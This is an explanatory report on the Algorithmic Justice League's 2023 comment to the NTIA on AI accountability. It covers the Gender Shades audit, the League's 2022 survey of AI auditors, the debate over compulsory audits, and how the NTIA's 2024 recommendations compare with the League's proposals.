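# The Algorithmic Justice League's 2023 comment to the NTIA on AI accountability

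## The League and its 2022 study of AI auditors

The Algorithmic Justice League is a US advocacy and research group that focuses on the harms of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Joy Buolamwini founded it in 2016, while she was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2023 the League answered a request for public comment on AI accountability, meaning how to hold the people who build and use AI systems responsible for the results. The request came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Anyone may answer such a request, and the answers are not binding. The League's answer drew on its own 2022 survey of people who audit AI systems.

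The League aims, among other things, to raise public awareness of AI's effects and build "the voice and choice of the most impacted communities". Buolamwini became its executive director in 2022, according to The Boston Globe's *Joy Buolamwini* (2022). The League is a project of Code for Science and Society, a fiscal sponsor (an organisation that gives smaller projects a legal and financial home). Foundations help fund it, including the Heising-Simons Foundation, which has given it a grant for art, research, policy guidance and media advocacy. The League is a campaigning group that also does research, which is relevant when it surveys a field it wants to change.

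### Gender Shades, an audit from outside

Buolamwini came to auditing after a face detection system failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask, though it easily detected a lighter-skinned friend's. She then ran her profile photo through four demonstrations of face analysis software. Two did not detect a face and two labelled her male, as she recounts in *Gender Shades*, the MIT Media Lab's set of questions and answers about the project that followed.

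To find out whether this was a quirk of one face, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products that guessed from a headshot whether the person was male or female. The existing collections of test photos were poor material for this. In the two they examined, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a product could fail on darker faces and still score well. They built a new collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin types. A dermatologist settled where each face belonged on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin type, and the researchers called the first three points "lighter" and the last three "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the photos through software from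 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. These were the error rates:

| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | All faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A buyer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products were fit for general use. Photo quality was an obvious alternative explanation for the differences in error rates, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on only the South African portraits, which were of comparable resolution and included both skin groups. On these, the three products' error rates ranged from 23.8% to 36.0% for darker-skinned women and were zero for lighter-skinned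 women.

Buolamwini sent the results to the companies in December 2017. IBM replied that it had already spent nine months on a more accurate replacement, and Microsoft said it had taken steps to improve. Face++ had not replied by early February. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which reported on a retest in August 2018, found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women had dropped by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first test, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

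The retest is consistent with the idea that publicly naming a company makes it fix its product, but does not prove it. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it is unknown how fast they were improving on their own, and IBM was already working on its replacement before it saw the findings. Still, the drop was large enough that the publicity probably had some effect.

All of these figures are now out of date. IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier in 2023, as the League recalls in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. The League carried the method into its policy work. Outsiders with no contract and no inside access had tested a product on people its makers had neglected, then published the results and named the companies.

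### Who performs an audit, and for whom

In 2022 the League published *Who Audits the Auditors?* (hereafter "the field study"), a survey of the people and organisations that examine AI systems as paid work or as advocacy. Buolamwini wrote it with Sasha Costanza-Chock of Northeastern University, Emma Harvey of Cornell University, Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Martha Czernuszenko, an independent researcher.

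The 2022 study is about algorithmic audits, which examine an AI or other automated system against stated expectations, such as accuracy, fairness or legal compliance. The auditor may report to the system's owner, the public, or someone else who can use the findings, such as a regulator or a court. Practitioners classify audits by who performs them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, says this is helpful because it separates the different incentives involved.

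In a first-party audit, the owner's own staff do the work. They have the most access, and none of the first-party auditors in the field study reported lacking the data or technical access they needed. But their employer decides whether to act on the findings and whether to disclose them, and outsiders usually never hear of them. In one exception, news outlets reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women.

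A second-party auditor is a contractor hired by the system's owner. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) includes both specialist firms and the "big four" accounting companies in this category. The client decides what the contractor can see, and 58% of second-party auditors in the field study said they lacked access they needed. The client also pays the auditor. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, told the League's interviewers why she can't insist on publication: "I can't demand [disclosure]. [Clients] simply won't hire me." After ORCAA audited the hiring-software company HireVue, critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and keeping the report behind a confidentiality agreement. Another hiring-software company, pymetrics, marketed a study as a "third-party audit" although it had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors; researchers protested in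 an open letter. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons from older kinds of auditing, finds clear precedent for auditors compromised by the companies that select and pay them.

Third-party auditors have no contract with the owner. Gender Shades was a third-party audit, as was the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of software that scored criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that the scores wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Third-party auditors answer to their readers, members or funders and can publish what they like, but they can only use what is accessible from outside. Half of those in the field study lacked access they needed. One, a journalist who uses automated tools to collect data from websites, worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that prosecutors might apply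 to breaches of a site's terms of service. The journalist felt threatened even though a federal court had ruled that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act.

### How the League surveyed the auditors

Costanza-Chock and colleagues began by cataloguing 438 people from 189 organisations who were involved in AI auditing "to some degree". The catalogue included auditors of all three kinds, campaigners, academic researchers and regulators. From it they chose ten leaders in the field and interviewed each by video for 45 to 60 minutes, asking about methods, standards, obstacles and what the auditor did about harm to real people. Only one of the ten was a third-party auditor.

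The team drew on the interviews to design an anonymous online survey, which was open from 23 September to 29 October 2021. They first invited people in the catalogue by email and social media messages, then posted the link publicly and sent it to the League's newsletter list. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had personally worked on an audit of an AI system, and only they saw the questions about audit practice.

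### What the auditors reported

Auditors mostly check what they can measure. Of the 46 who answered the question about what their audits covered, 78% examined a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, and the same share examined the quality of its training data. About half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision, and 24% checked whether whistleblowers had protection. Only 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and the rest largely built their own. An internal auditor at a social media company said in an interview that there were "literally no standards".

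The gap between what auditors value and what they do is widest on involving affected people, meaning anyone a system makes or shapes decisions about, whether or not they use it or know about it. Nineteen of 46 auditors (41%) called it critical to involve those most at risk of harm, but only two linked to an audit method that showed such involvement. On reports of harm from systems already in use, 35% either had not heard of harm incident reporting or did not include it in their audits, and another 30% considered such reports but did not treat them as critical. One interviewee whose company had a reporting system said it had not solved the problem.

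Auditors also rarely publish their work. Of the 43 auditors whom the survey invited to link to their work, seven linked to documentation of any kind and four to results. Several blamed confidentiality agreements. This is probably the least reliable of the findings about audit practice, because the survey was anonymous and linking to an audit would identify the auditor. Some auditors may have published work but withheld the link to stay anonymous. But the finding is consistent with another survey result, in which 37% of auditors reported that they needed the ability to publish a report and lacked it.

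Auditors ranked companies' reluctance to be audited and the cost of audits as the top two obstacles. Several interviewees attributed the reluctance to lawyers. Liz O'Sullivan, head of the audit firm Parity, described legal teams that see some protection in not knowing how much their models discriminate. Even when audits went ahead, 65% of 43 auditors had no commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 53% could not require changes before the system went into use. Four in five had recommended changes that the company never made.

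The questions about law went to all 152 respondents, who also ranked 13 possible regulatory measures.

| Proposed rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Compulsory audits | 95%, of whom some wanted them for high-stakes systems only (53% of respondents) and some for all AI systems (42%) |
| Compulsory disclosure of audit results | 82%, divided between full code, methods and outcomes (42%) and key metrics only (39%) |
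| Responsibility for harm on both vendor and client | 86% |
| Oversight of audits by several agencies, each in its own field | 73% |
| A legal definition of what an audit involves | 47%; the other 53% preferred standards and guidelines |
| Notice to people subject to automated decisions | Second of 13 priorities |
| Harm incident reporting | Third of 13 priorities |
| Accreditation of auditors | Among the bottom three; 75 respondents put it last |

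Accreditation here means formal recognition that an auditor meets set standards of competence and independence. It had little support, which is curious in a group that complained so much about the lack of standards. Disagreement over a legal definition of audits may help explain this. O'Sullivan feared that a law requiring "audits" without defining them would attract a rush of disingenuous firms, while O'Neil feared that legislators would define the term too narrowly.

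### How much weight the numbers can bear

The study's main weakness is its sample. Only 57 of the 152 responses came from the invited list, which is 13% of the 438 people in the catalogue. The other 95 came through the public link and the Algorithmic Justice League's newsletter, whose subscribers are not a neutral sample of opinion on whether the law should require audits. When the survey asked for the best auditors in the field, six respondents named Buolamwini, Raji and Timnit Gebru, the co-author of Gender Shades. Two of those three wrote the field study. They are also among the best-known auditors, so the answers are little evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with a survey that circulated among people close to the League.

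Costanza-Chock and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that their respondents may not represent AI auditors as a whole. Responses came overwhelmingly from the US, the UK and the EU, with only one each from Africa, Asia and South America. The team worked only in English and collected no data on respondents' race, sex or other characteristics. They also focused on professional auditors and did not systematically seek out community-led audits, a notable gap for an organisation that wants affected people to take part. Some people who evaluate AI systems but call their work something else, such as impact assessment, may not have thought the survey applied to them.

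Percentages for each kind of auditor call for particular caution because the groups were small. The respondents included 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so "half of third-party auditors" means about five people. At least 17 of the 56 auditors placed themselves in none of the three groups.

In their recommendations, the researchers also attribute the 95% support for compulsory audits and the 82% support for disclosure to "AI auditors", although both figures are shares of all 152 respondents, and they give no separate figures for the 56 auditors. Pooled figures can hide differences between auditors and other respondents. For example, 74% of all respondents disagreed that a bias audit may look only at outcomes and ignore the code, but just 33% of first-party and 38% of third-party auditors did. Even if all of the roughly eight respondents who did not back compulsory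 audits were auditors, about 48 of the 56 auditors (86%) backed them. But if everyone who did not back disclosure was an auditor, only about half of the auditors supported it.

Auditors also stand to gain from such a law, since it would require companies to buy what some of them sell. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field already driven largely by traditional auditing firms, standard-setting, share prices and venture capital. But auditors' self-interest cannot explain the 95%, because at least 88 of the 96 respondents who were not auditors also wanted compulsory audits. The more likely explanation is that the people who chose to answer shared an outlook, which recounting the responses cannot correct for.

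The survey is weak evidence that the field agrees on compulsory audits, and it is no evidence of what the companies that would be audited think. It is better evidence about practice, because auditors had little to gain by admitting that they seldom publish, that they can rarely show that affected people were involved, and that clients ignore their advice. The League's audience probably cares more than most auditors about publishing and involving affected people, so auditors outside it probably do less of both. The disagreements are also informative, because even this sympathetic group divided almost evenly over whether the law should define an audit.

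Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations based on these findings: mandatory independent audits against clear standards, notice to people subject to algorithmic decisions, disclosure of key audit findings, attention to real-world harm through incident reporting, direct involvement of the people most at risk, and formal evaluation and perhaps accreditation of auditors.

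## What the League asked for in 2023, and the objections

The NTIA published its request for comment on 13 April 2023 in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal of official notices. The agency asked what voluntary or compulsory measures could give outsiders "reliable evidence" that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. Commenters had until 12 June to answer any of the 34 questions and raise other issues.

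Several of the NTIA's questions covered topics the League had studied the year before. The agency asked what hindered independent audits, what audits cost and who should pay, and how the shortage of standards affected their use. It asked whether people affected by AI systems had adequate ways to contest decisions and get redress, meaning a way to have a decision corrected, be compensated or hold someone responsible. It also asked whether any of these measures could have much effect without legal standards behind them. The agency cited the League's study when warning that auditors must be qualified enough to produce credible evidence.

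The NTIA cannot order anyone to submit to an audit. It promised to use the comments in a report, so a proposal could become binding only if Congress, a state or an agency with the right powers took it up. The League's comment was one of more than 1,440 counted in the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, nearly half of whom objected to AI companies training on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Roughly 175 came from organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Of these, about 84 (48%) came from industry and about 65 (37%) from advocacy nonprofits.

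The text of the League's comment was not available, so the proposals below come from *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which the comment drew on. The comment may have worded them differently, left some out or added others.

### The six proposals, applied to a rejected job applicant

Suppose a Black woman applies for a job at a firm that screens applicants with software bought from a vendor. The software scores her below the firm's cut-off, and she gets a rejection email.

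The proposal for compulsory audits would have required both the vendor and the firm to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards. At present companies choose whether, how and when to have their systems audited, and many choose not to. Costanza-Chock and colleagues want to cover both parties because vendors tend to blame clients for misusing a product, while clients blame vendors for a flawed model. Here the vendor controls the model and the firm controls the cut-off, and either could have caused her rejection. The researchers also want regulators to be able to make companies act on audit findings. A federal privacy bill proposed in 2022 fell well short of this because it let companies carry out their own algorithmic impact assessments. *Automated Systems and Discrimination*, a blog post from The Nexus, measured the bill against the League's recommendations and complained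 about this provision.

Whether an audit would catch a fault that hurt this applicant depends on which groups the standards require the auditor to compare. In a hypothetical pool of 400 applicants, 100 each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, the software might pass 40 of the Black women, 60 of the Black men, 60 of the white women and 40 of the white men. Men and women would both pass at a rate of 50%, and so would Black and white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would find no disparity, although Black women would pass only two-thirds as often as Black men. In the field study, 65% of auditors reported checking combinations of characteristics, but so few shared examples of their work that the researchers could not verify this. Frida Polli, the chief executive of pymetrics, told the interviewers that a combination of traits is not itself a protected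 class, so adjusting an algorithm to help people with that combination might break the law against treating people differently.

An applicant may not know that software scored her, so she has no reason to ask how the firm reached its decision. The proposal on notice would require the firm to tell her. Costanza-Chock and colleagues also want the law to give her a way to opt out and a way to appeal. When a public body uses such a system, notice gives residents a chance to argue that it shouldn't. A legal duty to notify may not be enough, since companies have not always complied with the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The researchers would therefore have auditors check that the notice, the opt-out and the appeal work.

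The applicant would need the audit's findings to know how the software treats people like her. The disclosure proposal would require companies to release key results and methods. This is meant to solve O'Neil's problem with clients who refuse publication, since no client could then demand complete confidentiality from any auditor. The field study leaves open how public the findings should be, because full details could help competitors or people who want to abuse the system. It offers two models. Health inspectors publish restaurant results for anyone to read, whereas the airline industry keeps its safety audits in a database and releases them on request to vetted parties. The applicant could read a public summary herself, but with a closed database she would need the help of a researcher or lawyer with access.

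PricewaterhouseCoopers, a Big Four accounting firm, suggested a milder requirement in its own comment, which Goodman quotes. Companies would have to disclose any third-party assurance of their AI or say that nobody had done any accountability work on it.

If the applicant then complained, harm incident reporting would give her a standard channel. The proposal would require vendors and operators to report incidents and respond to them, and regulators would set the standards and keep databases. Existing arrangements are haphazard. Polli said that people could send pymetrics feedback but that the company did not solicit it, and some interviewees knew of no monitoring beyond social media. Of the auditors who answered, 42% said they needed access to incident reports but lacked it. Forty similar complaints about the same product, from applicants to different employers, would give an auditor something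 to test, whereas one complaint proves very little because most applicants for most jobs are rejected.

Other commenters supplied arguments and details for this part. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group that Goodman quotes, pointed out that audits before release may miss how a system behaves once people use it in a particular setting. ARVA, a nonprofit that runs a database of AI vulnerabilities, set out what a public database would need, including severity scores, known fixes, and a process for judging reports that outsiders can inspect.

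Under the proposal on affected people, regulators would make sure that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed. Job applicants might raise something the vendor's engineers had not thought to check, such as whether hiring software marks people down for years spent caring for a relative. But companies can hold the meeting and ignore what people say. An internal auditor at a social media company recalled plenty of design sessions and sticky notes, "and maybe a couple of product tweaks", but had never seen any of it reach the model, the code or the data. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, thought the work meant going to where people live and sitting with them, and said there was no rubric for it. This is probably the least developed of the six proposals, since it leaves open who would choose the participants and whether an auditor would have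 to act on what they said.

Last, someone would evaluate the auditors. A professional association, a public agency or an international standards organisation could accredit them, and would exclude those who carry out cursory audits or whom a client can easily fool. Costanza-Chock and colleagues ask only for formal evaluation and for policymakers to consider accreditation, because they worry that accreditation could become a formality or shut out journalists, academics and community groups. The worry is reasonable, because Buolamwini was a graduate student when she tested the face analysis products, and a rule that only accredited auditors may examine a system would probably have kept her from doing so.

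### What she would get at the end

All six proposals could work as intended and still leave the applicant without a job or any compensation. An audit measures how a system treats groups, so the software could pass even if it misjudged her, or fail without anyone reopening her application. Only the appeal deals with her own case, and the field study includes it in the recommendation on notice. The researchers expect litigation "when necessary", but none of the six recommendations creates a right to sue or to receive compensation.

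Other groups put more emphasis on redress. *Response to the NTIA's Request for Comment on AI Accountability Policy* (Oduro, Singh and Metcalf, 2023), written for Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, called for the law to mandate means of redress, along with impact assessments and documentation that the public can read. It argues that people cannot protect themselves from algorithmic systems without a statutory right to inspect them and demand changes. Like the League, Consumer Reports (2023), the product-testing and advocacy organisation, asked for independent third-party testing of high-risk AI. It also asked for individual due process rights and bans on technologies too risky to use. Audits work badly when the problem is a system's purpose rather than its error rate, and a ban would cover those cases.

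### Are the standards and the auditors ready?

Business groups objected mainly to making audits mandatory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, reported "strong apprehensions" about any requirement for third-party audits, arguing that the field still needed more research, standardisation and practitioners.

The League's own evidence supports the Chamber's description of the field, since hardly any auditors in the survey used a standardised framework. Unlike the League, the Chamber would let practice mature before anyone considers a mandate. But auditors named companies' unwillingness to be audited as their biggest obstacle, and it's hard to see how a profession can mature without willing clients. On the other hand, if audits become mandatory before standards exist, companies can comply with a superficial check, as O'Sullivan feared. The objection is therefore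 strong against a law that takes effect at once, but much weaker against one that sets standards first and requires audits later. The League's phrase "against clearly defined standards" fits the second kind of law, though the field study proposes no timetable.

The Chamber also objected to the cost. It said, without giving a source, that an audit or assessment costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It predicted that some small companies would merge or stay out of the market, and that vendors would pass the cost on to their clients. Auditors also ranked cost as a major obstacle, so the concern isn't just lobbying. The burden depends on who needs an audit. A vendor that spends $300,000 on an audit and sells to 200 employers can recover the cost by charging each $1,500. But the League wanted operators audited too, and a small employer that needs a separate audit of how it uses the software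 would have to pay for all of it.

Requiring audits only for high-stakes systems, which just over half of the League's respondents preferred, would limit the cost. A job applicant would probably still be covered. According to Goodman, even the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association, a trade group for banks and investment firms, named hiring among the high-risk uses that audits should focus on.

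### Would companies do it without a law?

Both the Chamber and the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, preferred voluntary frameworks. The Chamber's favourite was the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency, had released in January 2023. It gives organisations a process for finding and managing the risks of their AI systems, which they can adapt or ignore. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), a response to the NTIA's eventual recommendations, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that voluntary frameworks adapt better to a fast-changing technology, and that businesses should hire AI developers and engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers.

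A voluntary framework's flexibility is an advantage, as O'Neil's worry about narrow legal definitions suggests. But an employer that ignored the framework would not have to give a rejected applicant an audit, notice or a reply.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce answered that companies already have strong incentives to avoid harm, because harm brings lawsuits and bad publicity. But the threat of a lawsuit may also discourage a company from looking for harm, as it did with the legal teams O'Sullivan described. Whittaker likewise said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". These are a few people's accounts, but they come from inside the process.

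The Chamber argued that if governments pass laws on algorithmic bias, a company that has tested its own system and taken active steps to fix it should have an affirmative defence, meaning that proof of those steps could defeat a claim. Although the Chamber did not present this as a remedy for legal risk, the defence would make it safer for lawyers to approve an audit. It could also leave the applicant worse off, because the firm might defeat her lawsuit by showing that it had found the fault and begun to correct it.

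The business side disagreed about who should be responsible. Goodman reports that the Center for Data Innovation wanted regulators to focus on operators rather than developers, because operators make the decisions that most influence how an algorithm affects society. The Chamber was closer to the League. It thought developers should have to give clients enough instruction to test for bias, and should not be able to shift the whole burden to a client who used the product as directed. The Chamber's position seems better for hiring software, because an employer can change its cut-off but usually can't see how the vendor trained the model.

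AI companies also disagreed about compulsory measures. Among the comments that Goodman cites, Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) before release, and the AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, wanted mandatory audits. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on matters such as pre-release testing.

### Could audits strengthen the largest companies?

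A more awkward objection came from groups that share most of the League's aims. In August 2023, two months after the deadline, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center published the *Zero Trust AI Governance* framework. They distrusted both voluntary compliance and regulation that relies mainly on audits, especially audits by a company's own staff or contractors. In a passage that Goodman quotes, they warned that such schemes "further empower industry leaders, overburden small businesses" and weaken regulators. A large company can afford an audit more easily than its smaller rivals can, and can then cite the result when a regulator asks questions.

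The League's request for independent audits is a weaker answer to this objection than it seems. A company legally required to get an audit will normally hire the auditor, and the field study classifies hired auditors as second parties, however honest they are. The study's argument for disclosure assumes that contractors will keep doing much of the work. Mandatory publication would make it harder for a client to hide or misrepresent a bad result, and accreditation might deter the worst auditors, but the client would still choose and pay the auditor. The NTIA had invited comment on how to define "independence", and the Federal Register notice cited a European Parliament text on very large online platforms as one answer. Under that text, the European Commission would vet auditors, who would have to be legally and financially independent of the platform.

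Other commenters wanted audits to be one tool among several. Princeton CITP (2023), a group of researchers at the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, made "multiple, overlapping mechanisms" its first principle. Consumer Reports, which cited the field study, argued that audits need enforcement tied to clear legal standards, without which even a well-funded and well-meant audit can fail to bring reform. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 230 national organisations, also pressed for stronger standards and enforcement, according to Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Response to NTIA Request for Comment on AI Accountability* (2023). The League's proposals are compatible with these views, since they include standards and some means of making companies act on findings, but they cover how to examine a system in much more detail than what should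 happen to a company whose system fails.

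## What the NTIA recommended in March 2024

The NTIA published its report nine months after the comment period closed. According to Goodman, the report's principal author, an agency employee read all of the more than 1,440 comments. Roughly 175 came from institutions. Industry and advocacy nonprofits sent most of these, and universities and other research bodies sent about 15%. The NTIA (2023) had said in its request that it would also rely on "other public engagements", and its staff met many interested parties.

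While the NTIA was working on its recommendations, leading AI developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and disclosure in July 2023, and in October President Biden signed an executive order that gave federal agencies a range of tasks on AI. Goodman presents the NTIA's recommendations as a follow-on to that order.

### How information is meant to lead to consequences

Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which disclosure is not enough unless others use the information. Companies document their AI systems, disclose what they know and give outsiders access. Evaluators use this information to audit the systems or red-team them (attack them deliberately to find flaws). Courts, regulators and customers then act on what the evaluators find.

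For the rejected job applicant, the chain would start with the vendor telling the employer whose data it used to train the software. The employer could then check whether those people resemble its own applicants, which is an example Goodman also uses. The employer would tell the vendor how it had adapted the software and what had gone wrong. An independent auditor would test the software, and the applicant or a regulator could use the results in a legal claim. At present, the applicant would probably struggle to bring a claim. The Center for Democracy & Technology told the NTIA that people in her position may not know that an AI system helped make the decision.

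Goodman also says companies should have to prove that their systems work as claimed and are trustworthy. The report quotes the *Zero Trust AI Governance* framework on this point.

Most of the report is about information and evaluation. Goodman calls the question of how AI liability should work "largely beyond the scope" of the report. The League's proposals also leave that question mostly unaddressed.

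### The eight recommendations

Three of the recommendations ask federal agencies to work with companies, researchers and the public on guidance about audits and auditors, standard disclosures for AI systems, and how existing liability rules apply to AI. The documents that developers already publish illustrate the case for standard disclosures. Meta's description of its LLaMA language model listed the share of training data from each source, including the 4.5% that came from the code-sharing site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products and services.

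In two of its recommendations, the NTIA called for the government to pay for test data, computing power, expert staff and research into better ways of evaluating AI. Many commenters had complained that there were too few qualified evaluators, and the AI company Anthropic said people with red-teaming skills worked inside private AI laboratories at the time.

The last three recommendations would impose requirements or prepare for them. Agencies should require independent evaluations of AI systems that pose a high risk to people's rights or safety. The government should build up a central capacity to deal with AI risks that cut across industries. It should also require its suppliers, contractors and grant recipients to manage their AI responsibly. Goodman fairly directly rejects the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's position, writing that federal policy should not "lean entirely on purely voluntary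 best practices".

### The League's proposals compared with the report

The NTIA took up most of the subjects in the League's six proposals, usually in a weaker form.

| The League's proposal | The NTIA's position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory independent audits | Agencies should require independent evaluations of high-risk systems "as needed" | Narrowed |
| Notice to people subject to automated decisions | People should know when AI affects them, but no recommendation makes anyone tell them | Left out of the recommendations |
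| Disclosure of key audit findings | A national registry of "disclosable" audits | Narrowed |
| Harm incident reporting | A national database and a platform for receiving reports | Adopted, without a duty to respond |
| Involvement of affected people in audits | Involvement mainly in setting standards and audit criteria | Narrowed |
| Evaluation and perhaps accreditation of auditors | Guidelines that would probably include certification of auditors | Adopted |

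The report's analysis supports compulsory audits more strongly than its recommendation does. Goodman writes in the chapter on evaluations that audits are "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model". The recommendation lets each agency decide when audits are needed. It names no kind of system that must be audited, though it mentions health care and finance as sectors where certification before release deserves further thought. Hiring software could therefore go unaudited even if everyone agreed it was high-risk.

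Goodman agrees with the Chamber that auditing is immature, and concedes that requiring audits of every high-risk system may not yet be feasible. But Goodman argues that requirements could start later, and that the prospect of them would speed up the field's development, so the government should not simply wait for the field to mature by itself. This is a better answer than the Chamber's, because it gives reluctant companies a reason to hire auditors. But it also gives agencies an easy excuse for delay, because the NTIA set no test for when the field would be ready.

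The NTIA also agreed with the League that both developers and the organisations that deploy their systems should be accountable. Goodman lists commenters' suggestions for making mandatory audits cheaper, such as letting auditors build on a company's internal checks or run specific queries on a system's data without obtaining all of it. Both would help a small employer that needed its own audit.

The omission of notice matters most to the applicant. Goodman says that people should know when AI affects them, and notes that New York City already required employers to tell job applicants about certain automated tools. Respondents to the field study had also considered notice a high priority. Yet the recommendation on disclosure covers information such as a system's training data, performance and limitations. An employer could publish all of this and still send her a rejection email that did not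 mention software. The recommendations also give her no way to opt out or appeal.

The League got more of what it wanted on incident reporting. The proposed database would cover incidents that had caused harm and those that had not yet done so. Goodman cites as models the Food and Drug Administration's database of problems with medical products and a similar reporting system for aviation safety. Both collect reports about products or operations already in use, which is what the League wanted for AI. Goodman warns that a badly run system could attract too many reports, and that companies might contribute too few without incentives or a legal duty. The recommendation does not create such a duty or require companies to answer the people who complain.

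The contents of the audit registry depend on the meaning of "disclosable," which the recommendation does not define. A broad definition would let the applicant read how the software treats Black women, while a narrow one could protect the confidentiality agreements that auditors complained about in the field study.

The League wanted auditors to directly involve the people most at risk. The NTIA put more weight on involving them earlier, when experts write the standards and criteria that auditors will use. Goodman also thinks auditors should reflect the diversity of the people a system affects, and lists "incorporation of stakeholder participation" among the things commenters wanted evaluations to cover. An auditor could satisfy that item by checking that the vendor had consulted job applicants, without talking to any applicants.

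Taking part in standards work is also hard for people outside the industry. NTIA staff calculated that the international standards cited by commenters cost more than $1,700 in total. They also found at least one draft standard that people could read only by belonging to a standards body or going through a national member. Goodman recommends wider access and participation, but an unpaid community group would need money and time as well as permission to attend.

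The NTIA and the League had similar hopes and worries about certification, which the League calls accreditation. Goodman expects certification to help show that auditors are competent and independent, but warns that strict or concentrated control over credentials could reduce the number of evaluators. Goodman suggests that openness about an audit's methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, with or without credentials. Outsiders such as Buolamwini and Gebru could easily meet that condition because they published their methods.

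None of the eight recommendations gives a harmed person a new remedy. Oduro and colleagues had asked for a legal requirement to provide means of redress. The NTIA instead proposed that the government convene legal experts, affected communities and others to study how liability should work. It left open basic questions, including who should be legally responsible for harm and whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits. Goodman expects courts to answer many of these questions as cases arise. Better documentation and audits would help the applicant prove her case under existing discrimination law, but she would still need a lawyer and a claim that the law already recognises.

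### Audit-washing

Compulsory audits create a market for easy ones. Audit-washing is the use of a weak audit to make a system look safer or fairer than it is. Goodman credits the term to *Algorithmic Auditing* (2023), an article Goodman wrote with Julia Trehu. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the hiring software passes men and women at the same rate but Black women less often. The vendor could commission an audit that compared only men with women, get an accurate and clean result, and advertise the product as independently audited.

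The report contains several defences against this. Goodman reserves the word "audit" for independent evaluations, so a company's review of its own product would not count. An audit should at least test what the company claims about its system, but also apply criteria independent of those claims. Otherwise a vendor could pass by promising very little, for instance that its software saves recruiters time. Where no agreed standard exists, auditors should publish their methods and their basis for calling themselves independent. The government should be able to evaluate systems itself, and regulators should continue their own inspections whatever an auditor has found.

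Publishing the methods would probably have exposed the vendor in this example, because any informed reader could see that the auditor had not looked at race and sex together. It would be less effective against an auditor who chose reasonable tests and then interpreted the results favorably to please a client. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned the NTIA that companies may avoid rigorous auditors and prefer those who do superficial audits.

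The report leaves unclear whether an "independent" auditor can be paid by the company it audits. At one point Goodman treats independent evaluations as third-party evaluations, which suggests outsiders. But the report also presents financial auditing as an obvious model for AI, and there the company pays the auditor, which the League would call a second-party audit. The NTIA proposed prizes, bounties and research funding for independent evaluators, but none of its recommendations would stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor.

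Financial auditing has one stronger safeguard, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the collapse of Enron and other scandals. The board is a nonprofit corporation, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that inspects accounting firms and can discipline them. Goodman lists a similar board for AI auditors among the ideas that emerged from the comments. Such a board would give auditors a reason to fear someone other than the client, but it was not among the final recommendations.

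### How much came from the League?

The report has 400 footnotes, many of which quote commenters by name. None appears to cite the League's comment, but three cite papers that Buolamwini co-wrote.

One of the three cites the field study on a narrow point. Goodman uses it when noting that court decisions have not fully dispelled researchers' fear of legal trouble, even though the Supreme Court interpreted the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 2021 in a way that may make it safer for them to collect data from websites. The point supports the case for protecting outside researchers, which Goodman thinks deserves thorough examination, but it has little to do with the League's six proposals.

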